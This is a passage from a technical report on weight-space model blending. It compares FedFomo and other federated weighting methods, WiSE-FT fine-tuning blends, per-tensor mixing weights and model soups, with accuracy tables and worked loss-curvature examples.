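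The results on CIFAR-10 date from 2020 and use a small image network. In some settings, Zhang and colleagues grouped the images by visual similarity and gave each client images from one group. The FedFomo column shows the better result from the versions with five and ten downloads.

| Accuracy (%) | Training alone | FedAvg | Best other federated method | FedFomo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 clients, two classes each | 92.7 | 57.1 | 93.9 | 93.0 |
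| 100 clients, two classes each | 85.4 | 53.1 | 84.2 | 92.7 |
| 15 clients, two groups | 60.0 | 38.9 | 83.8 | 79.6 |
| 15 clients, five groups | 76.5 | 32.1 | 78.7 | 85.5 |
| 15 clients, five groups, shuffled targets | 20.4 | 23.1 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

FedFomo did best when there were many clients or several distinct groups, so that a client had both good and bad partners to choose from. With only two groups, another method beat it by four points.

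In the last row, the researchers shuffled the reference and test sets among the clients, so a client often had to perform well on a kind of image it had not trained on. FedFomo leads by 20 points because each client uses its reference set to find whose models suit the new target. But the reference set has about 670 labeled images on average, and none of the rival methods trained on them. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether blending beats fine-tuning on the same images.

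### What the first-order rule saves and when it errs

FedFomo scores each model separately and never scores a blend. A client with five downloaded models, its own new model and θ_old needs seven scores. For the six candidates (all but θ_old), the pairwise parabola method of Jeong and colleagues would need 21 scores, and a grid over the six weights in steps of 0.1 would need 3,003.

The drawback of this saving is that the scores of the original models contain no information about how the loss curves between them. In the example, the client's new model has a loss of 0.70 and the helpful one 0.50, and FedFomo puts ν at 0.6 on the line between them. If the loss on that line is a parabola, how good this choice is depends on the curvature c.

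| Curvature c | Loss at FedFomo's ν = 0.6 | Best ν | Loss at best ν |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.484 | 0.75 | 0.475 |
| 0.2 | 0.556 | 1 | 0.500 |
| −2 (a barrier) | 0.820 | 1 | 0.500 |

With strong positive curvature, the rule comes close to the optimum. With weak curvature, the client would do better to take the helpful model whole. If there is a loss barrier between the models, the client ends up with a worse model than it started the round with, and this can't be detected until the client evaluates the result. Frequent rounds from similar starting points make barriers less likely, but clients that start from their own personalised blends have less similar starting points than FedAvg clients do.

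The rule also rejects useful models. If the loss between two models follows a parabola, the slope towards the other model is the difference in loss minus c/2, and FedFomo leaves out the c/2. In this report's first example, blending a model whose loss was 0.50 with one whose loss was 0.60 lowered the first model's loss by 0.056. FedFomo would give the second model a weight of zero.

Dividing by the sum of the weights causes another error. If only one candidate improves on θ_old, it receives all the weight and replaces the client's model, even if its loss is only 0.001 lower. Evaluating the finished blend once would catch the worst of these mistakes, since the client could keep its best single model whenever the blend did worse.

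### Whose reference set decides

In FedFomo, the client that will use the model chooses the mixing weights, using local data that it never shares, whereas the parameter market relies on a broker with a central reference set. No one can mislead the client about the gain, and no one has to collect a representative sample of everyone's data. But the client has fewer examples to train on, because it must set some aside as a reference set. Zhang and colleagues tried reference sets of between 1% and 90% of the local data and found that accuracy dropped noticeably once the share went above half.

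FedFomo protects clients' models and data less than FedAvg does. Under FedAvg, the server doesn't need to keep an individual model after averaging it. FedFomo's server stores each model and sends it to other clients, who could keep it or try to extract information about its training data. The server's record of which clients benefit from whose models also reveals which clients have similar data. It would also be hard to charge for a model that the recipient already has. The auction of Cui and colleagues avoids this problem by having the server average the models.

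One of the two defences Zhang and colleagues tested adds noise to each client's training gradients to achieve differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any single example. A smaller privacy parameter ε means a stricter limit. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 71.6% without noise to 71.3% at ε = 6.9 and 66.0% at ε = 1.7.

The other defence sends a client only averages, one over all N models and one that leaves out model n. If leaving out a model raises the loss, that model gets a positive weight. Accuracy with this defence was 47.9%. The protection is also weak, because the client can recover model n exactly by subtracting N − 1 times the reduced average from N times the full average.

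In several newer methods, the server or the clients as a group set the weights. In *FedAPA* (2025), the server learns each client's weights by gradient descent on that client's loss. It sets the client's weight on its own model to 0.5 before rescaling, which stops any other model from outweighing it. *Federated learning framework for collaborative remaining useful life prognostics* (2025) describes a system for predicting when aircraft engines will need maintenance. Clients score one another's models on their own reference sets, and each model's median score sets its weight in a shared average, which limits the effect of one client with faulty sensors.

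Other researchers prefer a reference set that all clients share. *FedLBW* (2026) has the server compute each model's validation loss and give more weight to models with lower loss. This adds one evaluation per client in each round and works only where suitable validation data exist. *FedVG* (2026) gives more weight to models with small gradients on a fixed shared set, on the grounds that a client's own gradients reflect the bias in its data. A shared set suits a single global model, but a client that wants a model for its own users needs an evaluation that reflects that bias.

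### How much a small reference set can tell

*SAGE* (Xiao, Wang and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) poses the most serious challenge to client-side testing. Its networks have no server, and each client blends with just one neighbour per round. Before choosing a neighbour, the client sends some held-out inputs to its neighbours, receives their predictions and computes the losses itself, so the labels and the models stay private at this stage.

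Across twelve combinations of dataset, network and data imbalance, methods that always picked the neighbour with the best score did worse than picking one at random. When neighbours are nearly equal, the ranking is mostly noise. Xiao and colleagues' own method accepts a neighbour only if its advantage over a random choice exceeds a statistical margin, and otherwise picks at random. It stops testing once more evidence could not justify the extra tests. It performed as well as random choice and used 75.5% less testing than a fixed budget, so testing did not improve performance.

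Their theory gives an idea of the evidence required. With losses between 0 and 1, d neighbours, L rounds of testing and a failure probability δ, a client can certify the best neighbour once its number of held-out examples m exceeds

(8/Δ²)·ln(2dL/δ),

where Δ is the gap in loss between the best neighbour and the next. For five neighbours, four rounds, δ = 0.05 and a gap of ten percentage points in error, that is about 5,350 examples. With the 670 that a FedFomo client had, the guarantee covers only gaps above 28 points. These figures are cautious: Xiao and colleagues' lower bound, which applies to two neighbours, requires only about 20 examples for a ten-point gap. Both bounds quadruple, or nearly so, when the gap halves.

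FedFomo's good results are compatible with this. Its clients had very different data, so the gaps between partners were probably large, and Zhang and colleagues compared it with FedAvg rather than with random partners. Clients in *SAGE* also keep their final classifier layer private and blend only the layers below it, which probably makes a badly chosen partner less harmful. But they test the neighbour's complete model, including the layer they will not use, so the test predicts the quality of the blend only indirectly. Scoring the blend itself would require downloading the weights first.

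Choosing better weights may also be the wrong fix. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) measured how much of the gap between training alone and training on pooled data each method closed. Weighting clients by validation score closed about 10%, averaged over three runs, and two other weighting schemes did worse than FedAvg in the single run that included them. Giving each client its own output layers closed about 70%. Reweighting produces one model for everyone, so it cannot help two clients who need different answers to the same input.

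Zou, Shisher and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Personalized Adaptation via Federated-Local Model Merging*, do without scores altogether. Their method, POTARA, blends a federated adapter with a local one, both trained on the same large pre-trained model. It estimates the uncertainty of each adapter's parameters from the Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the training data determine them. Let s_F and s_L be the total variances of the federated and local parameters, and s_X their total covariance. The share of the local adapter is

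ν = (s_F − s_X) / (s_F + s_L − 2s_X).

With s_F = 1, s_L = 3 and s_X = 0.5, ν is about 0.17, and the blend's variance is 0.92, lower than either adapter's.

The formula gives each client a blend without a search, and Zou and colleagues report better results than competing methods with less communication. However, it minimises an upper bound on the loss that assumes both adapters are close to the client's optimum. Under that assumption, the blend depends only on how certain the two sets of parameters are. A federated adapter whose parameters are certain but wrong for one client could therefore receive most of the weight, and a few dozen held-out examples might reveal the mistake.

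## Blending a pre-trained model with its fine-tuned version

A developer who fine-tunes a pre-trained model has two models of the same shape and can blend them without a seller, a broker or other clients. The reason to blend them is that fine-tuning often makes the model less accurate under distribution shift, even as it improves accuracy on the target data, meaning data like those it was tuned on.

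Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, measured both effects on CLIP, a model trained on images from the web and their captions. CLIP turns pictures and captions into vectors, and the vectors of a picture and its caption match closely. To classify pictures, a user writes one caption per class, such as "a photo of a lemon", and CLIP picks the caption that best matches each picture. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples of the task. The caption vectors act as the network's final layer, so CLIP is a working classifier before any fine-tuning. A pre-trained model without such a layer could not serve as an endpoint of the blend.

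The researchers fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it there and on five test sets that share ImageNet's classes but contain different kinds of pictures:

- ImageNet-V2, a second test set that imitates the original one
- ImageNet-R, which has sculptures, paintings and other renditions
- ImageNet-Sketch, which has sketches
- ObjectNet, which has objects in unusual positions and settings
- ImageNet-A, which has photographs that a standard network mislabelled

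Fine-tuning the main CLIP model raised its accuracy on ImageNet from 76.6% to 86.2% but lowered its average accuracy on the five shifted sets from 73.3% to 68.6%. Accuracy fell by 12 points on ImageNet-A but rose by six on ImageNet-V2, the set most like ImageNet.

Scores on the target data do not reveal how much fine-tuning has hurt a model's performance under distribution shift. For example, two fine-tuning runs that differed only in learning rate were 0.3 points apart on ImageNet but as much as 8 points apart under shift.

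### WiSE-FT

That paper's remedy, WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning), blends the pre-trained and fine-tuned weights as (1 − ν)·θ_pre + ν·θ_ft. Wortsman and colleagues scored 21 values of ν, and the table gives the scores for seven of them for the main CLIP model.

| Mixing weight ν | ImageNet (%) | Average of five shifted sets (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
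| 0 (pre-trained) | 76.6 | 73.3 | 89.0 | 77.6 |
| 0.25 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 90.3 | 81.0 |
| 0.35 | 85.7 | 77.4 | 90.1 | 81.0 |
| 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 | 89.4 | 79.9 |
| 0.65 | 87.1 | 75.5 | 87.8 | 77.4 |
| 0.75 | 87.0 | 74.1 | 86.1 | 75.2 |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 86.2 | 68.6 | 79.8 | 65.4 |

The half-and-half blend beat both the pre-trained and fine-tuned models on ImageNet and on each of the five shifted sets. It beat the fine-tuned model by 8.3 points under shift and 0.6 points on ImageNet. On seven image datasets, it beat the fine-tuned model on the target test set by 0.6 to 2.8 points, even though the purpose of fine-tuning was to raise that score.

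Part of the explanation comes from a simpler version of the experiment, in which the researchers fine-tuned only the final layer. The output is linear in that layer, so blending the weights is exactly equivalent to taking a weighted average of the two models' raw scores. The two models made different mistakes, and the pre-trained model was more confident on the shifted sets, while the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet. Averaging raw scores gives more influence to the more confident model, which here was usually the better one.

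No such exact account exists when fine-tuning changes every layer. Wortsman and colleagues observed that accuracy at every ν was at least as high as the straight line between the accuracies of the two original models, but they did not determine why.

A common training technique gives the same kind of blend without a search. Many developers keep a running average of the weights during fine-tuning, μ ← βμ + (1 − β)θ, with β slightly below 1. If the average starts at the pre-trained weights, then after T steps it equals

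μ_T = βᵀ·θ_pre + (1 − βᵀ)·θ_avg,

where θ_avg is the average of the fine-tuned weights alone. This is a blend with ν = 1 − βᵀ. With β = 0.9999 and 10,000 steps, ν is about 0.63. The developer has therefore fixed ν by choosing β and the length of training, whereas WiSE-FT leaves ν open until after training, when each new value takes only an evaluation.

### Half and half, or a tuned weight

Wortsman and colleagues recommend ν = 0.5 when the developer has no knowledge of the domain. They base this on a comparison with the best ν for two sizes of CLIP, each fine-tuned either fully or in the final layer only. They scored each blend by the mean of its ImageNet accuracy and its average accuracy on the shifted sets, and the best ν beat 0.5 by between 0 and 0.4 points.

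The best ν was chosen by its test scores, which favours the tuned weight. A developer choosing among the same values of ν with a separate reference set could have gained at most 0.4 points on the summary score.

The gap was larger on individual test sets, up to 2.4 points on ImageNet-A for the smaller model. This isn't visible in the summary because the best blend for the target data differs from the best blend for the shifted data. In the table above, ImageNet accuracy peaks at a ν between 0.6 and 0.7, and the shifted average at 0.35. A half blend lies between the two peaks, where both curves are fairly flat.

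Tuning ν can do worse than not tuning it when the reference set resembles only the training data. Compared with using an untuned half blend, tuning ν on ImageNet pictures and landing at the ImageNet peak would gain 0.3 points on ImageNet but lose 0.9 to 2.0 points on the shifted average.

In other cases 0.5 was itself a poor choice. Wortsman and colleagues also tested ALIGN and BASIC-L, which learned from images and text as CLIP did, and ViT-H, an image model pre-trained on the JFT-300M dataset. YTBB-Robust, one of the CLIP tests, uses video frames.

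| Accuracy (%) | Pre-trained | ν = 0.5 | Fine-tuned | Best ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, YTBB-Robust | 95.8 | 89.7 | 66.5 | 96.0 |
| BASIC-L, average of shifted sets | 84.1 | 83.4 | 76.3 | 85.0 |
| ALIGN, ImageNet | 76.4 | 86.3 | 88.2 | 88.3 |
| ViT-H, ImageNet | 72.9 | 82.9 | 85.4 | 85.4 |

In each row one endpoint is much better than the other, and the half blend is worse than the better one. The parabola model predicts this, since a large difference between the endpoints moves the best ν towards the better model. For ViT-H, a blend at ν = 0.8 was within 0.2 points of the fine-tuned model on ImageNet and beat it by 2.2 points under distribution shift.

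The best ν also depends on the amount of fine-tuning data. With one labelled example per class, the pre-trained model beat one with a fine-tuned final layer on average over seven datasets, and small values of ν worked best. Larger values did better with more examples.

### Tissue images: a half blend that fails

*Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger failure. It compares methods for keeping image models accurate under shift when labelled data are scarce. In Camelyon, one of its three datasets, the model must decide whether a small image of tissue contains a tumour. The shifted test images come from a hospital that supplied none of the training images. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP on all 302,436 training images and, separately, on subsets of 3,000, 15,000 and 30,000.

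| Camelyon accuracy (%) | Target data, all training images | New hospital, all training images | Target data, average of small subsets | New hospital, average of small subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ν = 0 (pre-trained) | 50.5 | 51.6 | 50.5 | 51.6 |
| ν = 0.5 | 75.7 | 70.6 | 61.3 | 60.0 |
| ν = 1 (fine-tuned) | 99.5 | 94.3 | 91.2 | 87.7 |

CLIP's accuracy on tissue images is close to chance. A blend that is half CLIP loses 24 points of accuracy at the new hospital when the model is fine-tuned on all the training data, and 28 points when it is fine-tuned on the small subsets. With the small subsets, the half blend is also almost 10 points below the straight line between the accuracies of the two models, which contradicts the pattern from ImageNet.

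Blending can help even when the pre-trained model is bad at the task, as it did on iWildCam. This dataset has pictures of animals from camera traps, and its shifted test set comes from cameras in other places. In Wortsman and colleagues' test, the pre-trained model scored 15.5 on the shifted set on the F1 measure, which combines precision and recall on a scale to 100. The fine-tuned model scored 39.9 and the half blend 46.1. Singh and colleagues also found that a half blend with CLIP helped on iWildCam, at every amount of training data.

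A weak pre-trained model is therefore a warning sign, but the developer still needs to evaluate the blend. On Camelyon, Singh and colleagues scored ν = 0, 0.5 and 1 on held-out images from the target data and chose ν = 1, the fine-tuned model alone. This was also the right choice for the new hospital. The fine-tuned model was so far ahead on both kinds of data that it hardly mattered which kind was used to choose ν. They did not test values such as 0.8 or 0.9, so a blend with a small share of CLIP may still have beaten the fine-tuned model.

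Singh and colleagues report that WiSE-FT with CLIP was the only method to improve robustness significantly across all three datasets. On Camelyon, however, WiSE-FT used ν = 1, which is ordinary fine-tuning starting from CLIP with its caption-based final layer. The Camelyon result is therefore evidence for that starting point rather than for blending.

### Choosing the data that choose the blend

If the target data and the shifted data favour different blends, a developer who expects shift could take the reference set from shifted data. Buades and Lisani (2026) tested this in *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging*, using a smaller CLIP model and two versions of it that other researchers had fine-tuned on ImageNet. A barycentre is an average of points, and the anchor in the title is the pre-trained model P.

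1. Average the two fine-tuned models to get a third candidate.
2. For each candidate F, build eight variants F + λ(P − F), with λ equal to ±0.2, ±0.4, ±0.6 and ±0.8.
3. Score the variants by accuracy on the reference set, and replace a candidate whenever one of its variants scores higher.
4. Average the three updated candidates to get a fourth.
5. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for all four candidates with λ equal to ±0.01, ±0.02, ±0.03 and ±0.04.
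6. Keep the candidate with the highest accuracy on the reference set.

This takes about 60 evaluations and no training. In terms of the mixing weight, ν = 1 − λ, so the first round tries values from 0.2 to 1.8. Values above 1 go beyond the fine-tuned model and give P a negative share, so they are not blends, but they test whether fine-tuning stopped too early in some direction. Buades and Lisani do not report which steps the search accepted, so it is unclear whether going past the endpoints ever helped.

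They ran the search four times, each time with a different reference set. For ImageNet, the reference set was about 2% of the training images, and the test set was the official validation set. For ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, they used a random 20% of the images as the reference set and the rest as the test set.

The two merging baselines were a plain average, which gives each fine-tuned model a share of one half, and Model Stock. Model Stock also pulls the result back towards the pre-trained model, but it calculates how far to go in each layer from the geometry of the weights, so it needs no evaluations.

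| Test accuracy (%) | Reference set | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Average of the last three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | None | 63.34 | 31.78 | 67.72 | 42.23 | 47.24 |
| Fine-tuned model 1 | None | 78.20 | 23.84 | 58.69 | 41.35 | 41.29 |
| Fine-tuned model 2 | None | 78.40 | 25.03 | 59.18 | 41.38 | 41.86 |
| Plain average | None | 78.97 | 25.95 | 61.33 | 43.45 | 43.58 |
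| Model Stock | None | 79.67 | 32.39 | 67.10 | 47.06 | 48.85 |
| Search | ImageNet | 79.46 | 30.58 | 65.49 | 46.40 | 47.49 |
| Search | ImageNet-A | 76.35 | 35.71 | 71.50 | 48.28 | 51.83 |
| Search | ImageNet-R | 71.31 | 35.80 | 71.50 | 46.78 | 51.36 |
| Search | ImageNet-Sketch | 77.21 | 35.71 | 71.33 | 48.70 | 51.91 |

With ImageNet as the reference set, the search did worse than Model Stock on all four test sets, by 0.2 to 1.8 points. The search used sixty evaluations on this data, which is similar to the training data, while Model Stock is a formula that uses no evaluations.

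With a shifted reference set, the search beat every other method on average across ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. That average includes the dataset that supplied the reference images, so the other two datasets are a better test of transfer to a new kind of shift. Tuned on ImageNet-A, the search beat Model Stock by 4.4 points on ImageNet-R and 1.2 on ImageNet-Sketch. Tuned on ImageNet-Sketch, it beat Model Stock by 3.3 points on ImageNet-A and 4.2 on ImageNet-R. Tuned on ImageNet-R, it beat Model Stock by 3.4 points on ImageNet-A but trailed it by 0.3 on ImageNet-Sketch.

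So a sample of one kind of unfamiliar picture helped in choosing a model for other kinds, probably because a larger share of the pre-trained model improves results on all three shifted sets. All three derive from ImageNet's classes, and the pre-trained model beats both fine-tuned ones on each. The search tuned on ImageNet-R even got the best score on ImageNet-A, although its lead of 0.09 points is too small to mean anything. Transfer would probably fail between shifts that need opposite changes to the blend, as ImageNet-R and Camelyon do.

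The search scored lower than Model Stock on ImageNet, by 3.3 points when tuned on ImageNet-A, 2.5 when tuned on ImageNet-Sketch and 8.4 when tuned on ImageNet-R. The 8.4-point drop brought little benefit, because tuning on ImageNet-Sketch instead gave almost identical results on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, with ImageNet accuracy 5.9 points higher. Nothing in the procedure prevents such drops, because it scores blends only on its reference set. If that set mixed target and shifted pictures in the proportions the developer expects to meet, the score would reflect the drop in ImageNet accuracy.

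Buades and Lisani did not run a grid search for one ν, between the pre-trained model and the plain average, on the same shifted reference sets, so it is unclear whether their search needs three models. The gains could come mostly from the labelled shifted images, which Model Stock did not have, and only slightly from the more elaborate search.

### What a mixing weight for every tensor adds

A single ν applies the same proportion to every part of the network. *AlphaWiSE* (Jain, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lets the proportion vary. Unlike in WiSE-FT, both of its endpoints are fine-tuned. They began as copies of one model for matching sounds, pictures and text, and were trained on new sound classes in seven further phases. One copy used ordinary fine-tuning, which lets it learn new classes more freely. The other used elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to the parameters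 that mattered most for earlier phases and is meant to reduce forgetting.

The EWC model and the fine-tuned model shared a starting point, but there was still a loss barrier between them. After the last phase, the loss along the line from the EWC model (ν = 0) to the fine-tuned model (ν = 1) was as follows:

| Mixing weight ν | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0 (EWC model) | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.84 |
| 0.4 | 2.35 |
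| 0.5 | 3.66 |
| 0.7 | 4.99 |
| 0.9 | 2.88 |
| 1 (fine-tuned model) | 1.09 |

At ν = 0.7 the loss is higher than the 4.85 nats of a model that guesses at random.

The researchers then fitted mixing weights by gradient descent, starting from 0.5. They compared using one weight for the whole network with finer divisions, including one weight for each of the 499 tensors (the blocks of numbers that make up the network, such as one layer's matrix) and, at the finest level, one for each of the roughly 180 million parameters. Recall at 1 is the share of queries whose top result is correct. Here each query is a sound, the correct result is the matching text, and recall is averaged over the seven phases.

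| Model | Number of fitted weights | Loss after last phase (nats) | Recall at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC model alone | 0 | 0.69 | 0.290 |
| Fine-tuned model alone | 0 | 1.09 | 0.238 |
| Fixed ν = 0.5 | 0 | 3.66 | 0.227 |
| One weight for the network | 1 | 3.49 | 0.233 |
| One per type of parameter | 6 | 3.11 | 0.231 |
| One per group of layers | 40 | 0.89 | 0.308 |
| One per tensor | 499 | 0.93 | 0.304 |
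| One per parameter | 180 million | 0.49 | 0.301 |

Compared with an equal blend of the two models, one learned mixing weight raised recall by 0.006, and one weight per tensor raised it by 0.076. Separate weights let each part of the network have its own proportion, so the blend can leave the straight line between the models and go around the ridge of high loss. Forty mixing weights were enough for this.

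The 0.076 figure overstates the advantage of having many weights, though. The half blend sits on the ridge and is worse than either endpoint, so it is easy to beat. The single learned weight also did worse than it could have. The loss falls all the way from ν = 0.5 to ν = 0, so gradient descent had a downhill path to the EWC model, yet the fitted weight barely moved. An eleven-point grid search on the same loss would have returned the EWC model, which has a recall of 0.290. Using a weight per tensor improves on that by about 0.013.

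Even that gain depends on how a developer chooses the single weight. A fixed ν of 0.2 reached a recall of 0.309, slightly higher than using one weight per tensor. Its recall was also within 0.002 of the per-tensor result for finding sounds from pictures and within 0.001 for finding text from pictures. But its loss on the fitting data was higher than the EWC model's, so a developer choosing ν by that loss would have rejected it. Jain and colleagues point out that finding it would have required the test data.

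The fitting data probably caused part of this problem. They consisted of 840 stored examples plus a sample from the current phase. Both endpoints had already trained on the stored examples, so the loss favoured them, as training loss favoured APFL's local models in federated learning. The EWC model's loss was 0.69 nats on the fitting data and 4.31 on held-out clips from the same classes. The model with a weight per tensor had a higher loss than the EWC model on the fitting data but a lower one, 3.77, on the held-out clips. A grid search on held-out clips might also have found a good single ν.

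The parabola model makes it clearer how much extra mixing weights can reduce the loss. The first section gave the extra loss from using one shared weight when each block of layers has its own parabola. Jain and colleagues prove the same result for tensors that do not affect one another, and add that the best shared weight is the average of the tensors' optimal weights, weighted by curvature. For example, suppose a network has two tensors, one with a curvature of 0.6 and an optimum of 0.25, and the other with a curvature of 0.2 and an optimum of 0.75. The best shared weight is (0.15 + 0.15)/0.8 = 0.375, and using it instead of each tensor's own optimum raises the loss by ½·(0.6 × 0.125² + 0.2 × 0.375²), or about 0.019. If all the tensors have the same optimum, extra weights do not reduce the loss.

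The shared weight depends most on the tensors that differ most between the two models, since curvature grows with the square of the difference. In the EWC experiment, these were the large weight matrices, whose fitted weights averaged 0.25 to 0.31. The small normalisation and bias tensors averaged 0.44 to 0.48, so a single weight would move them closer to the EWC model than their own fitted weights do. The proof assumes a parabola, so it does not cover the ridge between these two models, and it does not apply to new data. A finer division can always match or lower the lowest possible loss on the fitting data, so it may overfit.

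Using one weight per parameter shows the risk of overfitting, because it meant fitting 180 million weights to at most 1,680 examples. This blend had the lowest fitting loss in the table, below both the pre-trained and fine-tuned models, but its recall was 0.003 to 0.008 lower than with one weight per tensor in all three search directions. It did slightly better on mean average precision, which scores the whole ranking of results. The fit with 499 weights needed few examples. Cutting the stored examples from 840 to 84, with the same number of optimiser steps, lowered recall only from 0.304 to 0.303.

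Gains from extra weights also vary with the task. On the same two models, one weight per tensor scored slightly lower than the half blend at finding text for a picture (0.230 against 0.233), and the fine-tuned model alone beat both, at 0.247. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R, two image benchmarks where models learn classes in stages, one weight per tensor gave final accuracy 0.4 and 0.2 points above the half blend's. On UrbanSound8K, a set of city sounds, the gain was 3.0 points. *Model soups* had already tested a learned weight per layer when averaging many fine-tuned models.

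## Model soups: averaging many fine-tuned models

Developers usually fine-tune a model several times, varying the learning rate, the training length and how the training images are altered. They then keep the version that scores best on held-out data and discard the rest. A model soup instead averages the best version's weights with those of some or all of the others. This extends the two-model blend to any number of models, and the developer again has to choose the proportions.

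### Averaging along one training run

Averaging snapshots from a single run came first. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, introduced stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which works as follows:

1. Train the network normally for most or all of the usual number of epochs.
2. Continue training with a fairly high learning rate, either constant or moving in cycles, so that the weights keep changing.
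3. Save the weights after every epoch, or at the lowest learning rate of each cycle.
4. Average the saved weights equally.
5. If the network uses batch normalisation, pass the training data through the averaged network once to recompute its statistics.

When the average w̄ already contains n snapshots, adding the next snapshot w gives (n·w̄ + w)/(n + 1), a blend in which w has weight ν = 1/(n + 1). The number of snapshots determines this weight, so SWA needs no reference set.

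On CIFAR-100, SWA raised the accuracy of a 164-layer ResNet from 78.5% to 79.8% with the same number of training epochs. On ImageNet, it raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 76.2% to 77.0%, but with ten more epochs of training than the baseline.

Izmailov and colleagues explain the gain geometrically. With a high learning rate, training moves around the edge of a region of good weights without reaching the middle, and the average of the weights it visits is closer to the middle. In one test, they trained a network from scratch at a constant learning rate. Individual snapshots had an accuracy of about 65%, while a network with their averaged weights reached 81.7%.

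They also measured training loss and test error along the line between a normally trained network and the SWA network. The normally trained network had a slightly lower training loss but a higher test error. A developer who chose a blend by its training loss would therefore have picked one far from the best, which is a good reason to use held-out data when choosing ν.

### Uniform, greedy and learned soups

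Wortsman and colleagues averaged the weights of models fine-tuned separately from the same pre-trained model. Their simplest recipe, the uniform soup, averages all the models equally. It needs no reference set, but a few bad models can ruin it.

The greedy soup uses a reference set to decide which models to include:

1. Score every model on the reference set and sort them from best to worst.
2. Start the soup with the best model.
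3. Average the next model equally with those already in the soup, and score the result.
4. Keep the new model if accuracy is at least as high as before. Otherwise leave it out.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the remaining models.

Sorting 72 models takes 72 evaluations, and testing whether to add each of the remaining 71 to the soup takes 71 more, for a total of 143. The finished soup can't score below the best single model on the reference set, though it can on other data.

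Greedy souping tests each candidate model on held-out data at only one mixing weight, which is ν = 1/(m + 1) if the soup already contains m models. If the loss between the soup and the candidate follows a parabola with curvature c, adding the candidate lowers the loss only if its loss exceeds the soup's by less than (c/2)·m/(m + 1). With a tuned ν, the limit would be c/2. Suppose c is 0.8, the soup is one model with a loss of 0.50, and the candidate has a loss of 0.75. The half-and-half blend has a loss of 0.525, so a greedy rule based on loss would reject the candidate, but a blend with ν = 0.19 would have a loss of 0.486. The restriction matters less as the soup grows, because m/(m + 1) approaches 1.

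The learned soup fits the proportions by gradient descent on the reference set. For k models, it minimises

Σⱼ ℓ(β·f(xⱼ; α₁θ₁ + … + αₖθₖ), yⱼ)

over the mixing coefficients α₁ to αₖ and a number β. Here xⱼ and yⱼ are the inputs and labels in the reference set. β multiplies the logits, like the temperature calibration described earlier for very wide networks, and fitting it keeps the search from rejecting a mixture merely because it is too confident or not confident enough.

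With two models and coefficients that add up to one, α₂ is the mixing weight ν, α₁ is 1 − ν, and the objective is the reference loss of the blend, apart from the temperature. But the formula does not require the coefficients to be positive or to add up to one, so it also allows combinations that are not blends, such as 1.3·θ₁ − 0.2·θ₂.

In practice, Wortsman and colleagues got better results by computing the coefficients with a softmax, which makes them positive and makes them add up to one. The learned soups in their experiments are therefore ordinary weighted averages. The researchers also tested a version with separate coefficients for each layer.

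### What the soups gained

The main experiment, from 2022, used 72 versions of a small CLIP model, each fine-tuned on ImageNet with randomly chosen settings. The reference set was about 2% of the training images, and the test set was ImageNet's official validation set. The last column is the average over the five shifted test sets used for WiSE-FT.

| Method | ImageNet (%) | Shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
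| Greedy output ensemble | 81.90 | 49.44 |
| Learned soup, by layer | 81.37 | 50.87 |
| Output ensemble of all models | 81.19 | 50.77 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Learned soup | 80.89 | 51.07 |
| Greedy soup, random order | 80.79 | 51.30 |
| Best single model | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Second-best single model | 79.89 | 43.87 |

The greedy soup contained five of the 72 models. It beat the best single model by 0.65 points on ImageNet and 2.9 points on the shifted sets.

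Learned coefficients did not clearly beat the greedy soup. With one coefficient per model, the learned soup was 0.14 points worse than the greedy soup on ImageNet and 0.32 points better on the shifted sets. Learning separate coefficients for each layer beat the greedy soup by 0.34 points on ImageNet and 0.12 on the shifted sets, but required fitting many more coefficients.

The uniform soup had the highest accuracy on the shifted sets without using any reference data, but its ImageNet accuracy was lower than the best single model's. As with WiSE-FT, selecting on ImageNet images mostly improved accuracy on ImageNet itself.

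Wortsman and colleagues also fine-tuned 58 versions of ViT-G, a much larger image model, and the greedy soup kept 14 of them. The soup reached 90.94% on ImageNet, compared with 90.72% for the single model that scored best on the reference set. On the shifted sets, the soup scored 85.02% and that single model scored 84.38%. The model with the best ImageNet test score reached 90.78%, but a developer could not have identified it in advance. The soup's ImageNet score was a record when they first reported it, although another model, CoCa, soon reached 91.0%.

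Gains on text were much weaker. The researchers fine-tuned five language models on four classification tasks, making 32 versions for each of the 20 combinations. The greedy soup beat the best single model in ten cases and tied in the other ten. Some of the gains were tiny. BERT's 0.7-point improvement on one task came from two of 277 examples. The reported scores are validation scores, so if the same examples guided the greedy selection, the soup could not have lost, and the gains are too high on average. The uniform soup did worse than the best single model in 19 cases and tied in one, probably because the random search included very high learning rates.

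Recent results on text are also mixed. *Limite 1B* (2026) trained three copies of one language model checkpoint on about 6 billion tokens and averaged their weights equally. The average beat all three copies and the original checkpoint on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. In *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), soups of up to four versions of a text-decision model, which differed only in their random seeds, gave no measurable gain on 743 test items. Two of these versions disagreed on 9.5% of decisions, while a soup of two differed from each of its members on 5.2%, so the soup behaved like a compromise between them.

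### Which models are worth averaging

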